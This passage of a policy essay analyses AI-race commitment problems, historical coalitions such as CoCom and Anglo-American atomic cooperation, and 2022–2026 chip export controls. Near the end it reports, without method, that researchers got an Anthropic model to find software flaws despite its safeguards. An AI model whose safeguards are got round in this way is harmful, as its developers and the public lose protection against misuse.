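A rival doesn't have to trust the leader completely to hold off from attacking. Patell and Guest argue that China may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it against China. Each doubt makes an attack less attractive, so weak promises may be enough to prevent one. These promises may also need to last only until China catches up. But Patell and Guest don't think the measures available now would fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States was about to gain decisive power and would use it to destroy China's government.

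Public statements can weaken those doubts. Readers in Beijing can reasonably take Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as evidence of what some Americans would do with a decisive lead, even though he doesn't speak for the government.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, watch foreign AI programmes closely and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Most importantly, it would make American society and its AI industry harder to damage by dispersing data centres, strengthening cyber defences and preparing to keep essential services running after an attack. The aim is to guarantee that an attacker would face retaliation.

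RAND colleagues David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose a similar strategy called "AGI Rideout". According to RAND, it aims to avoid disaster during the race, rather than to win or slow it. Resilience has an advantage over a promise because a government can build it without trusting anyone. If China also built resilience, it would have less to fear from an American lead.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others. If so, neither side will suddenly be able to disarm the other, and the commitment problem stays mild, as it does when the declining state's chance falls only to 0.3. Mazarr's plan is sensible in that case, but it offers less protection if change is sudden, when both sides would have the strongest reasons to break their pledges. Dispersing data centres would still make a successful first strike harder, but it would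 also leave rivals with more sites to inspect under any later agreement.

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that a gap between great powers matters only if it is large enough to undermine a country's security, and that Chinese AI leadership would not be an existential threat to a United States protected by nuclear weapons. If they are right, American AI leadership shouldn't be an existential threat to China either, as long as China's nuclear forces can survive an attack. An American promise to leave those forces alone, backed by limits on the weapons that could destroy them, would be narrower than a promise never to exploit an AI lead, and China could check parts of it by watching which weapons the United States built.

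Patell and Guest want the leader to promise not to use its future strength to destroy others, while Mazarr proposes a commitment not to attack AI projects, which would mostly restrain whichever side was falling behind. Each promise is easier to give in exchange for the other. Washington would also find it easier to make the leader's promise believable now, while other governments can still do it serious harm. The November pledge by Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions covers neither promise.

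## How earlier coalitions fared when power shifted

A leader's partners have to rely on its promises too. A country that gives up its own AI project, or helps deny chips to China, is betting that the leader will still share its technology once it no longer needs that country's help. Governments made similar bets in the twentieth century over atomic weapons, trade controls and wars, and some lost them within a few years.

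### Why partners join and leave

States lose money, trade or lives by joining a coalition, so its leader usually has to offer them something in return. In *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, Wolford describes this as a negotiation. The leader may offer cash, a share of the winnings or a say in strategy. It prefers partners who want the same outcome, because they ask for less, but it becomes less choosy when a partner would add a lot of strength. A leader that badly needs help can therefore end up with partners who agree with it on little else. In Wolford's data, such mixed coalitions break up sooner after a victory than like-minded ones.

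Partners also affect how an opponent judges the leader's resolve. If a partner fears a destructive war, the leader may soften its threats to keep that partner's support. In Wolford's models, this can make war more likely against a fairly weak opponent, who may underestimate the leader's determination. Against a strong opponent, the same restraint discourages a less determined leader from bluffing and helps keep the peace. China is strong, so the second result seems closer to the case of AI.

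Henke (2019) found in *Buying Allies* that the state that cares most about a military operation usually provides most of the money to bring others in. Some payments cover the cost of sending troops, while others are unrelated favours such as debt relief or a trade deal. Between 1965 and 1970, for example, South Korea received roughly $1 billion in pay and allowances for its part in the Vietnam War. The record is incomplete because both sides prefer to keep these deals secret.

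If partners join a coalition in exchange for benefits, they will probably leave when membership no longer seems worthwhile. A partner may become strong enough to do without the leader, or elect a government with different goals. The leader may also stop providing the benefits once it no longer needs the partners' help.

Leeds and Savun (2006) tested a version of this in *Premature Alliance Termination*, using 304 alliances that pairs of states signed between 1816 and 1989. They counted an alliance as ending early if a member broke it or both members replaced it with different obligations. They estimated how much various changes since the signing raised the risk of an early end.

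| Change since the alliance began | How Leeds and Savun measured it | Rise in the risk of an early end |
|---|---|---|
| A member's power | Its share of world power rose or fell by more than 10% | 88% |
| A member's political system | It moved at least 2 points on a scale of democracy or autocracy | 53% |
| Outside threat | The combined power of likely enemies fell by more than 30% | 62% |
| A member's other alliances | It formed an alliance with an outsider | 226% |

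If an alliance normally has a 3 percent chance of ending early each year, the chance that it ends early within ten years is about 26 percent. If a shift in power raises the yearly risk by 88 percent, the ten-year figure rises to 44 percent. This measure treats gains and losses of power alike, because a weaker member has less to offer, while a stronger one needs less help and has more reason to want to act as it chooses. A leader whose AI advantage is growing may therefore be a less reliable partner than one whose advantage is steady.

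The design of an alliance also seems to matter. Alliances that also covered non-military cooperation had a 62 percent lower risk of ending in a broken promise. The risk was 59 percent lower when one member was a major power and the other wasn't, perhaps because each got something different. Formal ratification made no clear difference to this risk. Agreements with a fixed term were much more likely to end in renegotiation, which is a gentler way to adapt to a change in power.

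These were formal alliances between two states, and only 7 percent of them were between two democracies. A coalition over AI would probably have more members, with a larger share of them democracies, and it might have no formal treaty. The figures are better evidence of what strains a partnership than of how long a particular one will last.

### Britain and the American bomb

The wartime atomic partnership between Britain and the United States is the closest precedent for sharing a decisive technology with one trusted ally. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in showing that a bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but British officials hesitated, partly because they thought they had more to give than to gain. By the summer of 1942 the American programme was overtaking theirs. John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering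 work was "a dwindling asset". The Americans soon began to restrict what they shared.

Churchill restored the partnership in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. This was a large future cost for access that Britain could have had on better terms two years earlier.

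In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their countries' atomic cooperation after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". That promise came under strain because, according to a US government paper in the State Department's records, the original agreement to cooperate had aimed only to finish the weapon as fast as possible for the two countries' wartime safety. Once Japan surrendered, the United States had the bomb and no longer needed British help to build it.

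Secrecy made the promise easier to abandon, because senators who didn't know about it could hardly weigh the consequences of breaking it. Congress didn't learn of the Quebec deal until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), after it had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that McMahon's original bill offered some international exchange of scientific information. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then hardened opinion, and the version that President Truman signed in August 1946 restricted the sharing of civilian as well as military data, with no exception for Britain.

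In January 1947 a few British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. A year later Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used atomic weapons, and let the Americans have more of the Belgian Congo's uranium, in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain tested its own bomb off Western Australia on October 3, 1952. Exclusion from American atomic work delayed Britain, but it also produced another nuclear power with its own factories and designers.

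Cooperation resumed when Britain had more to offer. In 1957 Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik frightened the US government into wanting capable allies. Congress then changed the law so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. The two countries signed an agreement on July 3, 1958, that covers nuclear materials, technology and information. Britain conducted 24 tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991. The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the need to renew it periodically.

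The episode supports the case for mid-sized countries building frontier AI together, since Britain regained access by proving it could develop the technology alone. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants fewer developers, because a leader that shares only with countries that already have the technology gives every excluded ally a reason to acquire it. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 also made no exception for allies, though it lasted weeks rather than twelve years.

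### What the nuclear monopoly obtained

While Congress was shutting Britain out, the Truman administration was offering to give up the bomb. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. The committee doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from diverting civilian material to weapons.

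Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, took a tougher version to the United Nations on June 14. He wanted swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb, destroy existing ones within three months, and negotiate the controls separately, and the permanent members would keep their vetoes.

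Each sequence required one side to trust the other. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory and abandon its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb in secret. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further.

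Some American choices made agreement harder. The US Navy began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, and the demand to suspend the veto would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment by a council that usually outvoted it. But a more generous offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and spies had given his scientists a detailed description of the American design. A state that expects to catch up has little reason to accept rules that would keep it behind.

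Shortly after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested a harsher use of America's nuclear lead. According to Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, Russell thought the United States could demand that every other country disarm or join it in a close military alliance. He thought this might require one or two short wars and would result in a new League of Nations under American leadership. In response to this line of thinking, Albert Einstein said that even a victorious war would require a ground invasion and leave Western Europe in ruins.

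Convergence Analysis seems to overstate the power of the nuclear monopoly when it suggests that it gave the United States at least the threat of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army was in central Europe. An American attack could have killed enormous numbers of people without preventing the Soviet Union from occupying its neighbours.

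The American nuclear monopoly ended on August 29, 1949, sooner than American intelligence had expected. During those four years, Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, local communists seized power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months. American bombs may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city, or from attacking Western Europe. Nobody can be sure, because he may have had other reasons for holding back. Despite its lead, the United States obtained neither Soviet disarmament nor international control.

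An AI lead might be easier to use than the atomic monopoly was. A government can't credibly threaten to destroy Moscow over every dispute, but with AI it could repeatedly disable a rival's computers without killing anyone. Still, the atomic case suggests that even an exclusive four-year lead in one technology may not make a rival accept the leader's terms.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

The United States had more success persuading its allies to withhold technology. In November 1949, it and several West European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had a small secretariat in Paris but no treaty. Any member could block a change to the lists of controlled goods or an exception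 for a particular sale, and each enforced the controls under its own law. CoCom was therefore more permanent than an ad hoc coalition but less binding than most treaty organisations.

American aid helped hold CoCom together at the start. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose that aid. As Western Europe recovered and needed less aid, its governments pushed for looser controls, and CoCom shortened its lists considerably in 1954. In 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union, despite American objections, and most other members followed.

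Washington also learned that it couldn't impose a wider embargo alone. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington lifted its sanctions that November. The allies accepted controls on goods with an obvious military use but not on a project they considered ordinary trade.

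The most notorious violation began at about the same time, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. The exporters told the authorities that the equipment was much simpler than it was. The scheme was discovered only because an employee of a Japanese trading company informed CoCom in 1985, after the machines had arrived.

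American officials argued that the machines let the Soviet navy build quieter submarines that would be harder to track. The size of this effect is disputed, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the sale. In 1987 members of Congress protested the sale by smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and a year later Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Japan tightened its export law and prosecuted the company and two of its managers.

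The case shows that a coalition can learn little from its members' paperwork. CoCom had no inspectors in Soviet shipyards and relied on national officials who often wanted their own companies to win the sale. CoCom recovered because the United States could threaten something Toshiba valued more than the Soviet contract, and because Japan depended on American protection.

CoCom lasted until March 31, 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and share information about some sales, but none can veto another's exports. Changing the lists requires consensus, so Russia can block additions aimed at it. The wider membership made the arrangement look more universal but left it without the common adversary that had justified CoCom's stricter controls.

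### Coalitions led by the only superpower

After the Cold War, the United States could fight most opponents alone, so it mainly needed partners for money, bases and political approval. The coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 supplied all three. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2001) argues that the coalition succeeded because Washington decided on its own to free Kuwait before looking for allies. It adds that Saudi leaders were initially inclined to let Saddam Hussein keep Kuwait while they defended their own border. This is a fair point in favour of leadership, but Washington still had to persuade others that its decision was in their interest.

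Persuading states to join was expensive. Henke reports that Washington forgave $7.1 billion of Egypt's debt, and that Syria received about $2.2 billion and an easing of American sanctions. Weitsman (2010), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, reports that foreign governments, led by Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion in extra American costs.

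Weitsman also found that this improvised coalition worked together more smoothly than NATO did in its 1999 war over Kosovo. Its members agreed on a clear goal, and most saw Iraq as a serious threat. Western and Arab forces kept separate chains of command, with a joint centre for settling disputes. Weitsman acknowledges that a weak enemy helped. The war also ended before disagreements about what to do next could split the coalition, though they did split it later. France withdrew from the patrols over northern Iraq in 1996, and by the end of 1998 only American and British aircraft were bombing the country.

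The 2003 war tested a looser coalition for much longer.

| | Gulf War, 1991 | Iraq War, from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Expel Iraq from Kuwait | Remove Iraq's government, then stabilise the country |
| UN authorisation to attack | Yes | None that most governments accepted |
| Partners that sent ground troops | 29 | 38 |
| Main flow of money | About $54 billion from other governments to the United States | About $1.5 billion from the United States to its partners in 2003–06 |

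Some partners wanted favours unrelated to Iraq. Henke notes that the US Commerce Department declared Bulgaria a market economy weeks before the invasion, after years of Bulgarian lobbying. Poland received almost $1 billion for its expenses over four years and hoped for easier travel to the United States.

Tago (2009), in *When Are Democratic Friends Unreliable?*, examined when such partners left, using monthly records of 37 partner states' positions. The analysis used a survival model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a country still in the coalition will leave. Sixteen countries withdrew on their own before the mission was over. National elections made withdrawal more likely, apparently because leaders wanted to stop opponents from campaigning against an unpopular deployment. Neither a change of leader after an election nor the strength of parliament's control over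 the use of force predicted when countries withdrew.

The timing of withdrawal announcements complicates this finding. Between 2003 and 2008, 51 leaders governed the 29 democracies that had sent troops, and 18 of them announced an early withdrawal. Only two did so in the two months before a national election. Some of the 18, such as José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero in Spain and Kevin Rudd in Australia, had just won office after promising to leave. Others had sent the troops themselves and announced the withdrawal in mid-term, often after deaths in Iraq. Tago's result may differ partly because withdrawals can be dated from the announcement or the exit, but in both accounts leaders responded to voters more than to Washington.

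The departures did little to stop the war. Between May 2003 and June 2005 the coalition lost a dozen of its 30-odd members, but the number of troops, most of them American, fell only from 173,000 to about 158,000, according to The American Prospect. A leader that supplies nearly all the capability can survive many defections, so its partners can't restrain it by threatening to leave.

Turkey had leverage because no other country could offer what the US Army wanted, a route for about 60,000 troops to invade Iraq from the north. Henke reports that Washington offered a package including a $4 billion grant or a much larger loan, along with military aid and trade concessions. Turkey's parliament rejected the plan on March 1, 2003, and the northern invasion didn't go ahead as planned. In AI, the Netherlands and Taiwan are closer to Turkey's position than to Bulgaria's, because the leader can't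 easily replace what they supply.

The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, asked much less of its members. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and participants promise to act only within national and international law to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. In December 2002, Spanish sailors had stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States had no legal grounds to seize the cargo and let the ship continue. Eleven governments agreed on the initiative's principles, and more than 100 have since endorsed them.

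The Proliferation Security Initiative grew because it asked little of its members, but this also limited what it could do. The United States closed some of the legal gap it left by signing separate agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many ships are registered, which allowed it to ask to board ships under their flags. China never joined, even though much of North Korea's trade passes through or near its territory. In October 2003 Germany and Italy helped to divert a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. American officials credited the initiative, but others involved described the operation as separate. A coalition can survive for decades if it asks almost nothing of its members, so its age alone is weak evidence that it works.

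### Did institutions bind the leader better?

NATO gives its smaller members more influence than these coalitions did, and this slowed its air campaign over Kosovo. The allies had approved only 51 targets when the bombing began, although the list grew to 976 by June 1999. Weitsman notes that each new target needed approval from NATO and national authorities, and that crews hit some of the same sites repeatedly while they waited. These delays are a large part of why Weitsman judges NATO less effective in war. They are also evidence that allies could slow the leader down, which matters to anyone worried about how a leader uses its power.

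The restraint was incomplete, and limiting an institution's strongest member can give that member a reason to act outside it. The United States kept some stealth aircraft and cruise missile missions under strict national control, occasionally surprising allies who saw unannounced aircraft on their radar. When the allies invoked NATO's mutual-defence clause after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Washington ran the opening campaign in Afghanistan largely outside the alliance.

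NATO has nevertheless outlived the enemy it was created to oppose, which Leeds and Savun's results suggest was unlikely. Its members had built a joint command, common equipment standards and a network of bases that would have been expensive to replace. They also found new uses for the alliance. France left the integrated command in 1966 and expelled NATO's headquarters, but it stayed in the alliance and rejoined the command in 2009. In December 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law makes formal exit harder, but no law can fully assure allies that a president will keep a promise to fight for them.

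The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its strongest members much less than the others. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to hand their weapons to anyone and to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is part of the reason, and so are American security guarantees and American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes.

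Nuclear inspections have not always detected violations or stopped the ones they detected. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected the sites it had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, but they couldn't stop the country from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

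As leader, the United States caused some of the failures. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States invaded two weeks later, and its own investigators afterwards confirmed that there was no such programme. The inspectors had given other governments good reasons to refuse to join the war, but they could not prevent it. In 2008 Washington persuaded other nuclear suppliers to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

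The monetary system that 44 countries agreed to at Bretton Woods in 1944 is a similar example. Under it, the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. It kept the promise for decades while its gold reserves were ample. When they no longer were, President Nixon ended the exchange in August 1971 without consulting the other members. The International Monetary Fund, created at the same conference, survived and took on other work.

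### What made coalitions last

Side payments helped bring countries into coalitions but did little to keep them there. Partners stayed longer when leaving would mean losing something they still needed, as Japan needed American protection and the American market in 1987. The leader stayed when it also needed its partners. Britain had a stronger position with the United States in 1958 than in 1946 because it had its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet threat had made the United States less confident that it could manage alone.

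Domestic support also mattered. The wartime atomic promise depended on two leaders and a few officials, and it didn't survive a Congress that didn't know about it. The 1958 agreement was backed by a public law. A promise about AI made only between a president and a few foreign leaders, or between a company and its chosen customers, would be as vulnerable as the wartime one. Publishing the promise and putting it into law wouldn't make it permanent, but a later government would at least know what had been promised before deciding to break it.

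All this evidence has a selection problem. Governments build strong institutions mostly when they already agree, so those institutions may last because of the agreement rather than the rules. The change from CoCom to Wassenaar fits this explanation, since many of the same governments chose much weaker rules once they no longer feared the same enemy. The finding that ratified alliances were broken no less often than others fits it too. Alliances linked to non-military cooperation had fewer broken promises, but friendly states may be more willing to form such links.

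Comparing 1943 with 1958 only partly solves the problem. The same two countries tried both arrangements, but Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb changed their interests at about the same time as the law changed. NATO after 1991 is better evidence that an institution can have an effect of its own. Its members' main shared interest weakened sharply, yet they kept the organisation and its habits of joint planning, which would have been hard to recreate when Russia became a threat again.

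Even if selection explains most of the pattern, the agreement behind an institution can be narrow. The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other states to have nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing might also agree on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists or preventing systems from escaping their developers' control. They would find it much harder to agree on limiting the American lead itself, because the United States would lose whatever advantage China gained.

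## How coalitions over chips and AI models have held so far

The United States at first acted alone to keep advanced AI chips from China. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most capable chips and the machines that make them, because both could help modernise China's armed forces. American equipment makers such as Applied Materials immediately lost Chinese orders, while their Japanese and Dutch competitors could still sell most of their products there. The controls would have been much less effective without Japan and the Netherlands, which both joined within a year.

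### Who changed course on chips

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with light. Both governments accepted economic costs. ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, said in early 2024 that export rules would affect 10 to 15 percent of its sales to China that year. By then, Beijing had begun requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

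The United States tightened its own rules in October 2023. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, the US government extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen, and moved its equipment rules closer to the Japanese and Dutch ones. It also applied American law to some older Dutch machines that the Dutch government had left uncontrolled. A year later the Netherlands took over licensing those machines so that Dutch officials would at least make the decisions.

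Since then the main reversals have come from Washington. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted all countries into tiers. Companies could ship chips fairly freely to 18 close partners. Most other countries faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, with exceptions for approved data centres. This middle tier included Singapore, Israel, India and several members of the European Union. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the administration didn't say what would come next. The withdrawal left the middle-tier countries better off, but they had no more say in it than in the original limits.

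The next reversal resulted from trade talks with China. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed one. In November it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains.

The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen whose Chinese parent was on the American blacklist. It said it feared that the company's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to run short of basic chips. The United States then settled its own dispute with China and suspended its rule, and the Dutch suspended their order nine days later. The Netherlands had its own reasons for acting, so the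 American rule was only part of the cause. But a coalition partner was exposed to Chinese retaliation while the United States, the coalition's leader, negotiated with China over that rule.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. By mid-May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy it, according to a Reuters report cited in Turner's *Pax Silica*. Deliveries were still held up, partly because Beijing wanted its companies to depend less on foreign chips.

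A Dutch official could reasonably ask why ASML should turn away Chinese customers while Nvidia courts them. Stricter limits on lithography machines make sense because a machine helps China make its own chips, whereas a chip gives it computing power for a few years. But the partners then bear the more lasting restriction, while the leader earns money from the sales that the looser one allows.

### The limits on rented computing

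Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it from data centres in other countries. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this rise to Chinese demand for rented chips.

Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The unit measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer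 across several buildings. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in an allied country starts serving a large Chinese customer, its owner needs permission from Washington, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The Commerce Department changed course here too. It had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had even supported a bill to give it authority over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its October 2023 rules prohibited such rentals all along. On that reading, a Malaysian operator that relied on the earlier advice may have been breaking American law for three years.

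The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will reach unauthorised users. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if they report monthly. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

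Washington has a good argument for the rule as a whole. Japan and the Netherlands gave up sales so that China would have less computing power, and this achieves less if Chinese companies can rent the same power in another country. The exemption for American firms is harder to defend as a security measure, though American officials can more easily inspect and punish those firms.

| Date | Decision | Who changed course | Effect on partners |
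|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on chips and chipmaking machines for China | United States | Their firms could still make many of the sales that American firms lost |
| July–September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch equipment controls | Partners, towards the American position | Lost sales and exposure to Chinese retaliation |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | United States | 18 partners favoured, most others limited |
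| May 2025 | Diffusion rule abandoned | United States | Limits gone, with no replacement announced |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended | United States, after talks with China | The Netherlands left to settle the Nexperia dispute |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to China allowed | United States | Partners' own controls stayed in place |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented computing | United States | New duties for data centres, and licences for five countries |

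### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, his administration launched a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration in Washington on December 12, 2025. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign that day, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*.

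The members of Pax Silica want to depend less on hostile suppliers, above all for the minerals that China dominates. India joined in February 2026. At the signing, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said its members were refusing "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). By August the initiative had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

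In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members "encourage" joint projects, "seek" solutions and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. They come closest to promising technology when they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI advances. The declaration also lists frontier models among the areas for partnership. It has no voting rules, inspectors, complaints procedure or terms for leaving. A member that quit would lose its place in joint investments and projects, but few of these existed in August. Bean names a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project for customs and shipping in Panama among the few results. He still considers Pax Silica the best available group for the purpose, because no country controls the whole supply chain and separate agreements let each member contribute what it does best.

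Pax Silica has an unusually broad purpose for an ad hoc coalition, but it is as easy to leave as others. In August 2026 Washington considered making membership more demanding. The State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed a related AI statement in June. According to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, countries that also joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization would be excluded. Only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first.

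The State Department had earlier described Pax Silica as "not about isolating others", in a release quoted by IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* (2026). An American official defended the new position by saying that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while helping China promote a competing one. That concern is reasonable if partners will share sensitive technology, but weaker for a government that mainly has minerals to sell. Kazakhstan shares a long border with China and would give up a good deal by choosing a side, while the declaration guarantees it nothing in return.

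On November 15 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and called protecting them a shared task, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on subjects from supply chains to the security of AI systems. The signatories hadn't settled on a name for the technology, and according to a footnote, some use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

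This declaration creates no binding duties or penalties either. More than half of Pax Silica's members did not sign it, including the European Union and the Netherlands, home to ASML, whose machines are among the most important parts of the supply chain. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups, according to VOA (2026). Within a day of signing, Singapore learned that it was one of five countries that would need licences for American chips. Membership had not protected it, so the threat of expulsion can't be much of a deterrent, and a government worried about its chip supply has more reason to fear the US Commerce Department.

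### Eighteen days in June

The directive against Anthropic's models affected allies much more abruptly than any chip rule. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Bessent about it, and the White House asked the National Security Agency for help. The agency replied that Fable's safeguards could be removed, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

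When officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision" (Politico, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included "deemed" exports, in which a foreigner gets access to controlled technology inside the United States, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter (carried by News Times, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for Americans too.

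On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a named list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to resume using Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Four days later it lifted the controls entirely, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained an extra safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access for testing, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

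### Was the order justified?

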